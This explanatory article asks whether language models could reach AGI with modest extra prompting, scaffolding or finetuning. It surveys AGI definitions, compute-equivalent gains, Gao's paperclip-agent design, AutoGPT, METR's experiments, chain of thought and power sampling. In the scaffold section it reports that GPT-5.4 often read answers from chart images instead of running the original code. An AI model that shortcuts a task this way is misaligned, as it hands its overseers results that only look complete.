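# Whether a language model could become AGI with modest extra prompting or finetuning

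## What the question asks

A large language model is a neural network that produces text by predicting, one piece at a time, what comes next. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is roughly an AI that can do or learn the range of intellectual tasks that people can. Since OpenAI released its language model GPT-3 in 2020, researchers have disagreed about how much work it would take to turn one into the other. Some think a good enough language model needs little more than the right instructions and some ordinary software around it. Others think it lacks something essential that prompting can't supply.

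The size of the gap affects who could build AGI and how much safety tests can reveal. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) puts the computing cost of training GPT-4 at around $50 million, which few organisations could spend. Many techniques for improving a finished model cost a tiny fraction of that. If such techniques were enough for AGI, many people could take the last step, and safety tests run just after training would badly understate what the model might later do.

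### Pretraining and the base model

Developers begin with a very large body of text, which they cut into tokens (words or fragments of words). The network receives the tokens so far and assigns a probability to every token that could follow. A training program compares this forecast with the token that actually follows, then adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine its output, so that the probability of the real token rises. For a text of T tokens, training pushes down the quantity

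loss = −(1/T) × Σ log p(token t | all earlier tokens).

A token the network gave a 50% probability adds 0.69 to the sum, and one it gave 1% adds 4.6, so confident mistakes add the most. GPT-3 trained this way on about 300 billion tokens. Nobody specifies which facts or skills the network should acquire. It learns whatever lowers the loss, and researchers dispute whether that includes a working model of the world.

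The result is a base model. To run one, a program feeds it some text, draws a token from the model's probabilities, appends the token and repeats. The model only continues documents. It takes no actions and keeps no memory of one text when it starts on another. Given "What is the capital of Peru?", it may well write "Lima", but it may also write a second quiz question, because its training text contained many lists of questions. So when a base model gives a useless answer, an observer cannot immediately tell whether the model lacks the ability or the text it was given did not call for an answer.

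### Four kinds of added work

Prompting changes only the text that the model receives. Instead of asking for the French word for "bread", a user can write "sea: mer, dog: chien, bread:", and the model will most likely continue with "pain". Researchers call this few-shot prompting, and it can improve results a lot. On SuperGLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests, the version of GPT-3 with 6.7 billion weights did better with solved examples in its prompt than the version with 175 billion weights did without them.

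A scaffold, which some organisations call a harness, is a program that runs the model in a loop and gives it tools, memory and instructions. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes one that does freelance jobs, such as drawing a floor plan, without changing the model's weights. A worker agent produces the files. A separate critic agent opens them, takes screenshots and checks the work against the client's brief. The worker revises until the critic accepts the result or the budget runs out.

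Finetuning changes a model's weights by continuing its training on a smaller, more carefully chosen dataset. To build WebGPT, OpenAI recorded 6,209 demonstrations of people using a web browser to answer questions and trained GPT-3 to imitate them.

Reinforcement learning is a form of finetuning that doesn't give the model example answers to copy. Instead, the model makes attempts, each attempt receives a score called the reward, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. OpenAI used it to train InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that follows instructions. People compared the model's responses, a second network learned to predict their preferences, and that network's scores served as the reward. The reward can also come from an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests. Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

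Commercial models have already been through the last two kinds of work (together called post-training) before any customer writes a prompt. Someone who asks whether "a language model" needs only modest additions may mean the base model or the finished product, which already contains a large part of those additions.

### Definitions of AGI

Under one definition, AGI already exists. According to Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig of Stanford University announced in a 2023 essay that AGI had arrived, because the language models of the time could do things nobody had directly trained them to do. On this view, generality is separate from skill, so the early language models were general even though they were clumsy, while a pocket calculator is narrow despite its superhuman skill.

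*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) sets a much higher bar, defining AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It divides cognition into ten abilities, following a standard theory of human intelligence, with each worth 10% of the score. A score of 100% signifies AGI. GPT-4, which belongs to the generation of models that the 2023 essay called AGI, scored 27%, and GPT-5 scored 57%. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but both models got zero for storing new long-term memories.

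OpenAI's Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...". A system with a full score on Hendrycks and colleagues' measure could still fall short of this definition, because a well-educated adult could not step into most occupations without training. They state that they measure human-level and not "economy-level" AI. Perhaps the most direct test of OpenAI's definition is the Remote Labor Index, for which the Center for AI Safety and its partner Scale Labs give AI agents real freelance projects and ask human judges whether the result is at least as good as a paid professional's. The best agent managed 2.5% of projects when the index appeared. Less than a year later, Anthropic's Fable 5 reached 15.8% (The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* gives 16.1%). A high score would be weaker evidence that a system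 meets the definition than a low score would be that it falls short. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, point out that the tasks in such tests are well-defined and relatively self-contained, so an agent could master them and still be unable to take over a whole job.

A fourth definition concerns learning. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, a September 2026 post by the foundation behind a series of puzzle tests, describes AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human does. A system could meet only one of the last two definitions. If developers spent years training a model in every common occupation, it might outperform people at most work and still learn a new board game far more slowly than a child. A model that learned as efficiently as a person but had no professional knowledge yet would meet only the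 fourth definition.

Real systems already show a milder form of this split. ARC-AGI-3, the foundation's current test, requires a system to work out the rules and goal of an unfamiliar game without instructions. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% or 99.9% on it, depending on the scaffold. The same model scored 41.4% on AutomationBench, a test of multi-step office workflows, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*. Neither test is equivalent to the definition it resembles. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* cites ARC Prize's organisers, who do not regard a perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 as proof of AGI.

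Whether a system learns "efficiently" also depends on where the counting starts. ARC-AGI-3 compares the number of actions that a system and a person take inside the game. Joscha Bach, an AGI researcher whom Musser interviewed, would also count what the system read beforehand, because he thinks a truly intelligent system should not have to read the entire internet first. By that standard, no amount of extra prompting or finetuning could make a language model AGI, since it already needed too much text in pretraining.

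*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) applies several such definitions to the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The claim held only under the definition based on task performance. It failed under those based on cognitive profile, learning efficiency and graded levels of capability (Google DeepMind's scale places frontier models at its first level, "Emerging AGI"). Under the economic definition, it could not be judged without evidence about the replacement of labour. A single author chose the definitions and did all the scoring, so the result is more an illustration than a measurement. But it suggests that better test results alone are unlikely to end the disagreement.

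### What counts as modest

The other vague word in the question is "modest". People measure it in at least four ways: by human effort, share of pretraining compute, number of examples, or the cost of running the finished system. If pretraining costs $50 million, a finetuning run at 1% of that costs $500,000, and one at 0.01% costs $5,000. Measured as a share of pretraining compute, nearly everything Davidson and colleagues examined was cheap.

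The other measures often give conflicting results. For example, OpenAI researchers improved a verifier, a model that rates proposed solutions to mathematics problems, by having people mark every step of a solution as right or wrong. The finetuning took about 0.001% as much compute as pretraining, but it also took 800,000 labels, or about 1,100 hours of human work at five seconds a label. An earlier verifier needed only 7,500 training problems and 0.05% as much compute as pretraining. But for each question, the model had to write 100 candidate solutions and the verifier had to rate them all, which multiplied the compute needed for an answer by about 200. Finetuning Minerva, a Google model for scientific and mathematical questions, used about 10% as much compute as pretraining, but running it took no more compute than before.

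Human effort is the hardest of the four to define, because it covers both finding a technique and applying it. A prompt may take a minute to type, but researchers may have spent years discovering that prompts of that kind work. Davidson and colleagues left labour out of their estimates.

Running costs should also be judged against the value of the work. The Center for AI Safety allowed Fable 5 up to $150 for each freelance project. The Decoder puts the value of all 240 projects at $144,000, or $600 on average, so $150 looks modest, though it would be far too much for answering an email. A better scaffold can also cost less. At Astra's highest reasoning setting, ARC Prize recorded 62.7% for about $26,000 with its standard harness, which carries forward only the notes the model saves. A harness that also preserved the model's earlier reasoning raised the score to 98.6% and cut the cost to about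 $17,000, because the model could reuse work it had already done.

### Compute-equivalent gain

Comparing techniques requires a common unit, because ten extra points on a mathematics test and ten on a reading test are different amounts of progress. In December 2023, Davidson and colleagues proposed one called the compute-equivalent gain. To calculate it, researchers measure how well a model trained with compute C performs with the technique, then estimate the compute C′ that a model without the technique would need to perform equally well. The gain is C′/C. A gain of 5 means that the technique improved performance on that test as much as using five times the training compute would have.

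Toolformer shows how the estimate works. It is a small model finetuned to call a calculator, a search engine and other tools. Training it took about 1.5 × 10²² arithmetic operations, and training GPT-3 took about 3.1 × 10²³, roughly 20 times as many. Toolformer still beat GPT-3 on tests of factual knowledge, mathematics and dates, so its gain on those tests was more than 20. On translation it showed no significant improvement despite having a translation tool, so its gain there was about 1.

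The survey sorted techniques into five types. It called them all "post-training enhancements", a broader term than the usual "post-training" because it includes prompts and scaffolds that involve no training. One example of each type follows, with estimates by Davidson and colleagues.

| Type | Example | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as share of pretraining compute | Running cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
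| Tools | Toolformer | over 20 on some tests, about 1 on translation | about 0.1% | unchanged |
| Prompting | Chain of thought: the model writes out its steps before answering | about 9 on several tests | none | up to 10 times |
| Scaffolding | LATS: the model searches through a tree of possible attempts | over 10 on a coding test | none | about 80 times |
| Choosing among solutions | A verifier rates 100 candidates | over 26 on a mathematics test | about 0.05% | about 200 times |
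| Better data | Minerva: finetuning on carefully cleaned scientific papers | about 5 on easier tests, over 67 on the hardest | about 10% | unchanged |

Most of the techniques had a gain above 5 and some exceeded 20, while finetuning typically cost less than 1% of pretraining. This is evidence that cheap additions can greatly improve performance on particular tasks. It is weak evidence about any single technique, because the survey included no experiments. Davidson and colleagues took their numbers from papers whose authors were promoting a method and had good reason to pick tests on which it did well. One of the largest gains in the survey, over 3,900 for InstructGPT, was measured by asking people which responses they preferred, which is what the training had optimised. InstructGPT showed no gain on many standard language tests.

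The choice of comparison models can also distort the estimate. The estimate for chain of thought uses Google's PaLM models, the largest of which was trained on too little text for its size. That weakness makes the technique look stronger than it is. When Davidson and colleagues repeated the estimate with a different family of models and eight tests, most of them less mathematical, the gain on seven of the tests shrank to between 1.2 and 2. On the eighth, the larger model did worse than the smaller one, so the calculation was meaningless.

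That last problem arises on any test where extra training compute hardly improves performance, because any technique that does improve it will appear equivalent to an enormous increase in compute. For Minerva with majority voting (the model answers many times and submits the most common answer), one way of fitting the trend gave a gain of 1.2 million on a mathematics test. The survey itself called this kind of result implausible. The ratio is undefined when a bare model cannot attempt the task at all, such as operating laboratory equipment, which it can do only with a scaffold. This makes the measure harder to use for judging the distance to AGI, since the additions that matter most may be the ones that make new kinds of task possible.

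One also cannot multiply the gains together to estimate how far many cheap techniques would reach in combination. Davidson and colleagues suspected diminishing returns when several techniques serve the same task, but had too little data to check. Their figures are also dated, because they describe models from about 2020 to 2023, before developers began to train reasoning models with large amounts of reinforcement learning.

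### Elicitation and capability creation

A compute-equivalent gain measures how much better a model performs, but not where the improvement came from. A base model that responds to a quiz question with another quiz question may still be able to answer the first one. Prompting it to give the answer is elicitation, which means bringing out an ability the model already has. Capability creation means giving the model an ability that no feasible amount of sampling would have revealed before.

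Researchers probe the difference with a measure called pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If each sample is independent and correct with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

Suppose a model solves a problem in 2% of its attempts. The chance that at least one of 64 attempts is correct is 1 − 0.98⁶⁴, or about 73%. If finetuning later raises the model's first-try success rate on this problem from 2% to 73%, it may only have made a rare answer common. If the original rate had been one in a million, 64 attempts would have included a correct answer about 0.006% of the time, and a rise to 73% would look much more like a new ability.

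Sampling a model many times can reveal abilities that a few samples would miss. AlphaCode, a system from DeepMind, generated large numbers of candidate programs for each coding problem and used tests to narrow them down to ten. Davidson and colleagues noted that a version with 300 million weights and a million samples outperformed one with 9 billion weights and a thousand samples, even though the larger version took about 100 times as much compute to train. The small model could evidently write many of the correct programs, but it did so very rarely.

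Pass@k can overstate how useful a model is. It credits the model with a correct answer that may be unrecognised among 63 wrong ones, so it translates into useful performance only where a verifier, such as a set of tests for a program, can pick out the right one. A correct answer may also be luck rather than evidence of a hidden ability, since random guessing on a four-option multiple-choice question is almost certain to succeed within 64 tries. The line between elicitation and creation also depends on the budget, because a larger budget makes more samples feasible. The distinction still affects how much work remains, because elicitation can only draw on what pretraining has already put into the model. Researchers dispute whether reinforcement learning goes further.

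## Agents made by prompting GPT-3 and GPT-4

In August 2020, a few months after OpenAI introduced GPT-3, Leo Gao (2020) described in *Building AGI Using Language Models* how to turn such a model into an agent with little more than prompts and ordinary software. GPT-3 had no goals and no memory of past interactions, so Gao proposed supplying both from outside the model. He did not define AGI, but the system he had in mind could pursue an open-ended goal in the real world. He called it a "proto-AGI" and presented it as a thought experiment because he thought GPT-3 was too weak to make it work.

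### From prediction to a world model

The design relies on the claim that a model which predicts text well enough must also contain a model of the world. The average loss in pretraining has two parts:

average loss = H + D.

H is the Shannon entropy of the language, the unpredictability that remains even for a perfect predictor. D measures how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones. Training can reduce D but not H. Gao argues that a model gains most by learning spelling and grammar first, because they affect the loss far more than meaning does. After that, it can improve only by getting subtler things right, such as staying on topic, being logically consistent and predicting how people and objects behave. For example, "warm" and "frozen" are equally grammatical endings to "She left the glass of water in the freezer overnight, and by morning it was", so a model that gives "frozen"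 a much higher probability has learned something about what freezers do to water.

OpenAI's results with GPT-3 showed the loss still falling as models grew, and Gao thought this might continue until D was close to zero. At that point, nobody could tell the model's writing from a person's. A user could then consult its world model by describing some events and asking what happens next. The answer would approximate what an average person on the internet would expect, which may differ from what would actually happen.

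Gao wrote that his biggest assumption, and the one most likely to be wrong, was that larger language models will develop better world models. He thought developers would probably get the loss close enough to H, but wrote that nobody knew how close was close enough. According to one of his footnotes, if someone has to generate N texts of L tokens each to get one good one, the model needs to improve by only about log₂(N)/L bits per token to reach that quality routinely. For one good text in five, at 200 tokens each, that is about 0.012 bits per token. Since a barely visible change in the loss can make a large difference to the writing, a loss curve does not show when a model will be good enough to plan with.

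### The paperclip agent

An agent needs a way to choose actions in addition to a world model that makes predictions. Gao's example goal was to maximise the number of paperclips the agent owns. He expected that asking the model directly for the best action would fail, because a single answer would have to account for too many possible consequences, so his design breaks the question into smaller ones.

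The program gives the model a description of the current situation and asks for a list of things the agent could do. It then describes a sequence of actions and asks for the result. In Gao's example, the agent looks up the cheapest paperclips on eBay and spends $100 on the first item, and the model has to predict how many paperclips it will have. Monte Carlo tree search combines many such answers. It plays out n imagined sequences from an action and takes the average result as that action's value:

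value of an action ≈ (1/n) × Σ (paperclips at the end of each sequence).

Suppose three imagined eBay purchases yield 5,000 paperclips, 6,000 paperclips, and none because the seller never delivers. The average is about 3,700. If buying wire and a bending machine yields an average of 9,000, the program picks that. The program can't search every branch, so it uses most of its computation on those that look promising.

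The chosen action will usually be vague, like working out the cheapest way to buy paperclips. The program prompts the model to divide it into subgoals, such as checking prices on Amazon, until the steps are concrete enough to carry out. The model then translates each step into code, shell commands or keypresses, which a computer executes. Other software converts the results, such as a web page or a screenshot, into text. The agent's memory is a running text description of the situation. The model adds a summary of each observation and periodically deletes what no longer matters. None of this changes the model's weights, though Gao said finetuning might be necessary if prompts and examples did not produce the right kinds of answers.

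Tree search makes errors in the world model more harmful. The program chooses the action with the highest predicted result, so if the model wrongly predicts that one odd purchase will yield a million paperclips, the program will make that purchase. Averaging many answers reduces random errors but not errors the model makes every time.

*Can you get AGI from a Transformer?*, an essay from the same period, raised the broader doubt that a neural network might not efficiently learn procedures that engineers can program directly. For example, engineers programmed DeepMind's game-playing program AlphaZero to use Monte Carlo tree search, which a network could in principle learn to imitate during training. Gao's design avoids this problem for tree search by putting the search in the surrounding program. Zhao, Lee and Hsu (2023), in *Large Language Models as Commonsense Knowledge for Large-Scale Task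 Planning*, later built a similar planner, in which a language model supplied commonsense guesses about the world and suggested actions while tree search did the planning. But if general intelligence requires other procedures that training does not find, someone has to identify and write each of them, which may take more than modest extra work.

### AutoGPT

AutoGPT brought a simpler version of this loop to a wide audience. According to IBM's *What is AutoGPT?*, Toran Bruce Richards, founder of the software company Significant Gravitas, released it on 30 March 2023, about two weeks after GPT-4 came out. The user typed in goals, and the program called GPT-4 repeatedly to pursue them. Fortune (2023) described BabyAGI, a similar program released around the same time, as a way to run a campaign for more Twitter followers or even a content marketing business.

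Weng (2023) reproduces the instructions that AutoGPT sent to the model. These instructions listed the user's goals and 20 commands, including searching Google, writing to a file, running Python code and starting another agent. Short-term memory held only about 4,000 words, so the model had to save important information to files immediately. In each reply, the model had to write its reasoning, a plan, a criticism of its own approach and one command, in a fixed format that the program could read. The program executed the command and used the result in the next call.

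AutoGPT had most of Gao's components, including subgoals, memory kept as text, and output in the form of commands. It lacked the tree search, so it carried out the command the model proposed without comparing the imagined results of several commands.

AutoGPT's runs often failed. Sequoia Capital's *Agents on the Brain* describes similar agents that repeated the same task in a loop, or invented a step and got stuck because they received little outside feedback. Weng traced these problems to three limits of the model. It could take in only a small amount of text at once, which left little room for history and instructions. It was poor at changing a plan after an unexpected error. Its replies also sometimes broke the required format, so a lot of AutoGPT's code was for interpreting them.

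Small error rates also compound over long tasks. If an agent gets each step right 95% of the time and can't recover from a mistake, it will complete a 20-step task only 36% of the time. Understanding AI's *Reinforcement learning, explained with a minimum of math and jargon* illustrates why recovery is hard for a model that learned by imitation. A researcher named Ross trained a neural network on recordings of his driving in a racing game. The network drove correctly for a few seconds, then drifted to the side of the track and fell off. A good driver rarely gets that close to the edge, so the recordings contained few examples of how to get back. A language model has a similar problem when its mistakes lead to a situation that few documents describe.

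In *On AutoGPT*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that he thought the looping was easy to fix and expected several large jumps in capability as developers improved the agent's parts. He also predicted that their work would soon show which tasks were hard for the model itself and which only needed the right scaffold.

### Memory and executive function

Seth Herd's *Capabilities and alignment of LLM cognitive architectures* (2023) gave a theoretical reason to expect such jumps. Herd, who had spent about 20 years studying how the brain directs its own thinking, compared a language model to a person with excellent automatic language skills but no executive function or episodic memory. Executive function includes choosing a subgoal, checking whether it succeeded, noticing repetition and stopping to think before an important decision. Episodic memory is the recall of particular past experiences.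 Herd called a system that adds such abilities to a model a "language model cognitive architecture" and counted AutoGPT as an early example.

Adding executive function and episodic memory requires only more calls to the model and a searchable store of text. To imitate executive function, the program could periodically prompt the model to check whether its recent steps look repetitive. It could also prompt the model to forecast an option's reward and risk, and request another forecast if the combined score is too low. For episodic memory, the program saves a record of each step and later retrieves the records that most resemble the current situation. Herd expected the two to reinforce each other. For instance, if an agent fails to order a hairbrush, an extra call to the model could identify which part went wrong, and the program could then look up earlier orders from similar websites.

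Herd considered this a very plausible route to AGI at or above human level, which individuals and small companies could advance because it needed no expensive training. But he thought these additions were unlikely to make the models of 2023 capable of threatening humanity, and he acknowledged that AutoGPT had so far accomplished little of real use. A weakness in his argument is that the same model both acts and evaluates its actions, so if it can't detect that it is stuck, a prompt asking whether it is may not help.

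### METR's measurement of training against scaffolding

In March 2024, METR, an organisation that tests what AI agents can do on their own, published an experiment that separated the effects of training and the scaffold. The 195 tasks, from 12 families, included solving programming puzzles, making rough numerical estimates, repairing faulty servers and answering difficult science questions with web access. METR had not used any of the tasks to develop its agents, and it believed that none were in the models' pretraining data. Each agent could use up to 500,000 tokens per task, by which point its performance had stopped improving.

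METR first tested the GPT-4 base model in a basic scaffold that could run shell commands and Python code. The prompt included an example of an agent at work for the model to continue. This agent succeeded on 5% of the tasks. METR then tested two post-trained versions of GPT-4 in the same scaffold, OpenAI's initial release from March 2023 and its June 2023 update. The June version succeeded on 30% of the tasks.

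METR then kept the June version and improved the scaffold. It switched to OpenAI's chat format and added tools for browsing, vision, file editing and structured reasoning. In the final and most elaborate agent, GPT-4 proposed eight actions at every step, and a reward model chose between them. The reward model was another copy of GPT-4, which METR had finetuned on 8,947 human ratings of actions. Together, these changes raised the success rate from 30% to 38%, but both figures have a margin of error of six points, and the increase was not statistically significant. By contrast, OpenAI's post-training had improved performance about as much as switching from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4 did in METR's most elaborate scaffold.

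So most of the improvement came from OpenAI's finetuning, and little from the scaffolding METR built around the finished model. This is evidence that prompts alone can't turn a base model into a capable agent, at least for a model like GPT-4. The agents of spring 2023 already used models that OpenAI had post-trained, and their elaborate instructions may have made them worse. On METR's tasks, an August 2023 version of AutoGPT did noticeably worse than the basic scaffold with the same model.

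The experiment does not show that the finetuning was modest, because METR did not estimate what OpenAI had spent on it. It also doesn't cleanly measure the effect of prompting, because the final agent depended on a finetuned reward model. The success rates don't distinguish between eliciting existing capabilities and creating new ones. That would require a pass@k test of the base model with many more attempts.

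METR gave reasons why its estimates might be too high. It chose tasks whose difficulty would reveal differences between these agents, and it included some task families only if a GPT-4 Turbo agent had solved at least one of the tasks METR tried. It also spent only a day or two improving the base model's prompt. A better prompt might have raised the 5% figure and narrowed the gap that post-training appears to have closed.

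METR also had reasons to think its estimates might be too low. It could finetune GPT-4 only through OpenAI's public service, which allowed imitation of examples but not reinforcement learning. Full access to the weights might have produced much stronger results. METR also left out obvious techniques, such as finetuning the agent on human demonstrations. Its main concern was dangerous capabilities, and OpenAI may have optimised those less than the skills in these tasks, leaving more room for easy improvements. Finally, METR put most of its effort into the GPT-4 agents. If GPT-3.5 Turbo would have done better with equal effort, the jump between the two models was smaller than it seemed, and the gains from post-training and scaffolding were larger in comparison.

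### Scaffolds around models trained as agents

Developers have since trained their models much more heavily to act as agents. *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compared METR's general scaffolds with the coding products that Anthropic and OpenAI had optimised for their own models. It measured each model's time horizon, roughly the length of task that the model can complete half the time. For Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Code beat a simple loop of acting and observing in 50.7% of resampled datasets, so neither was clearly better. For GPT-5, Codex beat METR's scaffold in only 14.5%. The comparison may be slightly unfair to the products, because people normally use them interactively and METR's tests had no user. For example, GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended a task by offering further help.

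Results on SWE-bench, a test in which models fix real software bugs, also suggest that scaffolds now matter less. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design, gives scores for Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 33.6% to 53.6%, depending on the scaffold. For the later Opus 4 and Opus 4.5, the range is only 73.2% to 77.6%. The range may have narrowed partly because the survey lists six scaffolds for the older model and three for the newer ones.

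*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) tested three open-weight models on 642 programming tasks in three scaffolds, and found that the choice of scaffold mainly affected how many tokens the models used. Kimi K3 used 2.6 million tokens per solved task in a scaffold with only a command line, and half as many in one that also had tools for reading, searching and editing files.

Other experiments have found much larger effects on performance. Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, tested agents on 39 tasks that required them to reproduce results from scientific papers by running the original code. GPT-5.4 solved 94.9% of the tasks in the Codex scaffold but only 51.3% in another scaffold, CORE-Agent. But Claude Opus 4.6 did better in CORE-Agent than in the other two scaffolds they tried with it. It solved every task in CORE-Agent and 82.1% in OpenCode.

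Behavior recorded in the logs of these runs explains much of GPT-5.4's low score. In CORE-Agent, the model often tried to read the answer from an image of a chart, frequently after failing to get the code to work. Agents in CORE-Agent were also more likely to abandon the original code and write their own. Across all scaffolds, agents that repaired the original code succeeded 95.2% of the time, compared with 67.8% for those that rewrote it. GPT-5.4 solved every task in at least one scaffold, so even allowing for some lucky attempts, it probably had most of the abilities that CORE-Agent failed to elicit.

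*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites a similar gap for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which scored 68% in a scaffold made for programming and 34% in a general one. In both cases, an unsuitable scaffold seems to have kept the model from using much of its ability, which is different from a clever scaffold adding 30 or 40 points to the score of a decent simple one.

Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, found a gap that is harder to explain this way. GAIA tests general assistant tasks that involve web browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. Starace ran five models in three scaffolds and found that, on the harder tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 scored up to 28 points higher with a separate planning step than in a basic loop. For GPT-5.5, the gap between the best and worst scaffold was only 6 points. Starace had predicted that more capable models would be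 less sensitive to the scaffold, but the results did not support this. The 28-point gap excludes runs affected by a software fault and falls to 14 points when they are included. The basic loop also had different tools. Starace ran every model with its reasoning mode off, so the planning step may have replaced reasoning that the models would normally do themselves.

There is also some evidence on Herd's proposed additions. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of coding agents, describes an experiment that tested the parts of a scaffold separately. Long-term memory raised the score by 5.6 points and tools raised it by 3.3, while the system prompt (the standing instructions) lowered it by 2.3. The gain from memory was modest, but memory may matter more in longer tasks than in short coding tests, and GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 rose sharply when the scaffold preserved its earlier reasoning.

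Developers can also train a model to suit a particular scaffold, which makes it hard to separate the model's contribution from the scaffold's. In a test on ten scenarios, *AgencyBench* (2026) found that Claude Opus 4.5 did 20.5% better with Anthropic's own agent software than with a general scaffold. GLM-4.6, an open-weight model from another company, did 10.6% better with Anthropic's software, possibly because its developers had trained it to work in that environment. DeepSeek ran its own model in eight scaffold configurations, including Claude Code and Codex, to check that its abilities did not depend on any one of them, and reported in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) that performance remained robust.

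## Reasoning obtained by prompts, sampling and small finetuning

METR's tasks required long sequences of actions, and prompting a base model barely improved performance on them. Much smaller changes have helped far more on short problems with a single correct answer. In 2022, adding one sentence to the prompt roughly quadrupled a model's score on two arithmetic tests.

### Chain-of-thought prompting

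*Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) changed only the worked examples in a few-shot prompt. Such examples usually pair a question with just its answer. Wei and colleagues wrote out the intermediate steps for eight questions, and the model then wrote its own steps before answering a new one. One of the new questions was about a cafeteria that had 23 apples, used 20 and bought 6 more. The model answered 27 when the examples gave only answers, but when they included steps, it worked out that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9.

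On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, eight such examples raised the score of Google's PaLM from 17.9% to 56.9%. A version of GPT-3 finetuned for these problems and combined with a verifier scored 55%. PaLM was a base model with 540 billion weights and had not been finetuned, but Wei and colleagues presumed that the GPT-3 models they prompted in the same experiments were versions of InstructGPT, which OpenAI had already finetuned.

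The technique helped only models with about 100 billion weights or more. Smaller models wrote fluent but illogical steps, and often did worse than when they answered without steps. That threshold has since fallen substantially, and several of the later experiments described here use models with about 7 billion weights.

A model runs once for every token it writes, so writing out steps gives it more computation before it answers. To test whether the extra computation alone explains why steps help, Wei and colleagues had models write a row of dots instead. The dots gave no real improvement, and neither did steps written after the answer, so the content of the steps seems to matter. Wei and colleagues also read 50 solutions in which LaMDA, another Google model, had reached the right answer, and found the reasoning sound in all but two.

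In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) prompted models to reason without giving them worked examples. They added "Let's think step by step" after the question, let the model write, and then prompted it for a final answer. With a version of InstructGPT, this raised the score on MultiArith, a set of multi-step arithmetic problems, from 17.7% to 78.7%, and on GSM8K from 10.4% to 40.7%. Google's PaLM improved by similar amounts, from 25.5% to 66.1% and from 12.5% to 43.0%, so OpenAI's finetuning can't be the only reason the added sentence works.

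The wording made a large difference. On MultiArith, "Let's think" alone gave 57.5% accuracy, and "Abrakadabra!" gave 15.5%, slightly less than no added text. Wei and colleagues saw a similar effect when they tried to get a model to reverse a list of five items. Two of them could not write a prompt that worked, but a third wrote one that let the model do the task perfectly. They concluded that a standard prompt gives only a lower bound on what a model can do.

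The improvement was also uneven. The step-by-step prompt hardly helped with one-step arithmetic problems. On CommonsenseQA, which asks questions such as where someone would find a well-used toy car, it lowered the score from 68.8% to 64.6%.

### Sampling from a sharpened distribution

A good prompt still contains some human knowledge about how to approach a problem. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, left the prompt alone and changed how a program draws answers from the model. They expected that the answers a base model considers most probable would be right more often than its typical ones. Their method therefore aims to draw each complete answer x with probability

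p(x)^α / Σ p(y)^α,

where p is the model's own probability, α is a number above 1, and the sum runs over every possible answer y. Setting α to 1 would leave the model unchanged. As α grows, the most probable answer crowds out the rest.

Developers already do something similar when they run a model at low temperature, which raises the probability of each possible next word to a power. But sharpening word by word can give a different result from sharpening whole answers. Suppose a model begins with word A 60% of the time and word B 40% of the time. A leads to three answers, each with an overall probability of 20%, and B leads to a single answer with a probability of 40%. Squaring the probabilities of whole answers gives B's answer a weight of 0.16 and each of A's answers 0.04, so B's answer ends up with a probability of 0.16/0.28, or 57%. Squaring word by word gives A a weight of 0.36 and B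 0.16, so B's answer gets only 0.16/0.52, or 31%. Low temperature favours A because A is the more likely first word, even though each answer that follows it is less likely than B's. In a mathematics problem, A might be a common first step after which no continuation is much more likely than the others.

No program can add up the weights of all possible answers to a real question. Karan and Du used the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, which needs only the ratio of two weights, so the unknown sum cancels. The program has the model write a block of 192 tokens. It then picks a random position in the text so far and has the model rewrite everything after it. The new text replaces the old with probability

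min(1, [p(new)^α × q(old given new)] / [p(old)^α × q(new given old)]),

where q is the chance that a rewrite turns one text into the other. After ten such attempts, the program adds another block. The procedure never checks whether an answer is correct, and the model's weights stay the same.

Karan and Du compared this with reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. They report results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an Alibaba base model specialised in mathematics, on competition problems (MATH500), short programming tasks (HumanEval) and graduate-level multiple-choice science questions (GPQA).

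| Method | MATH500 | HumanEval | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 49.6% | 32.9% | 27.8% |
| Low temperature | 69.0% | 51.2% | 35.3% |
| Power sampling (α = 4) | 74.8% | 57.3% | 38.9% |
| Reinforcement learning | 78.5% | 53.7% | 39.9% |

Power sampling came within four points of reinforcement learning in mathematics and beat it in programming, which the reinforcement learning had not covered. But low temperature, which needs no extra compute, accounts for 19.4 of the 25.2 points that power sampling gained on MATH500. The comparison is also weak evidence about reinforcement learning at its best. Karan and Du's training lowered the HumanEval score of a third model, Phi-3.5-mini, from 21.3% to 13.4%, so that run was easy to beat.

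The method generated about 8.84 times as many tokens as ordinary sampling. This multiplier is N × T/(4B), where N is the ten rewriting attempts per block, T is the average answer length of 679 tokens and B is the block size. Because the multiplier grows with answer length, an answer ten times as long would take about 88 times as many tokens as ordinary sampling of the same length, with the same settings. This extra computation is needed for every question, whereas a developer runs reinforcement learning once.

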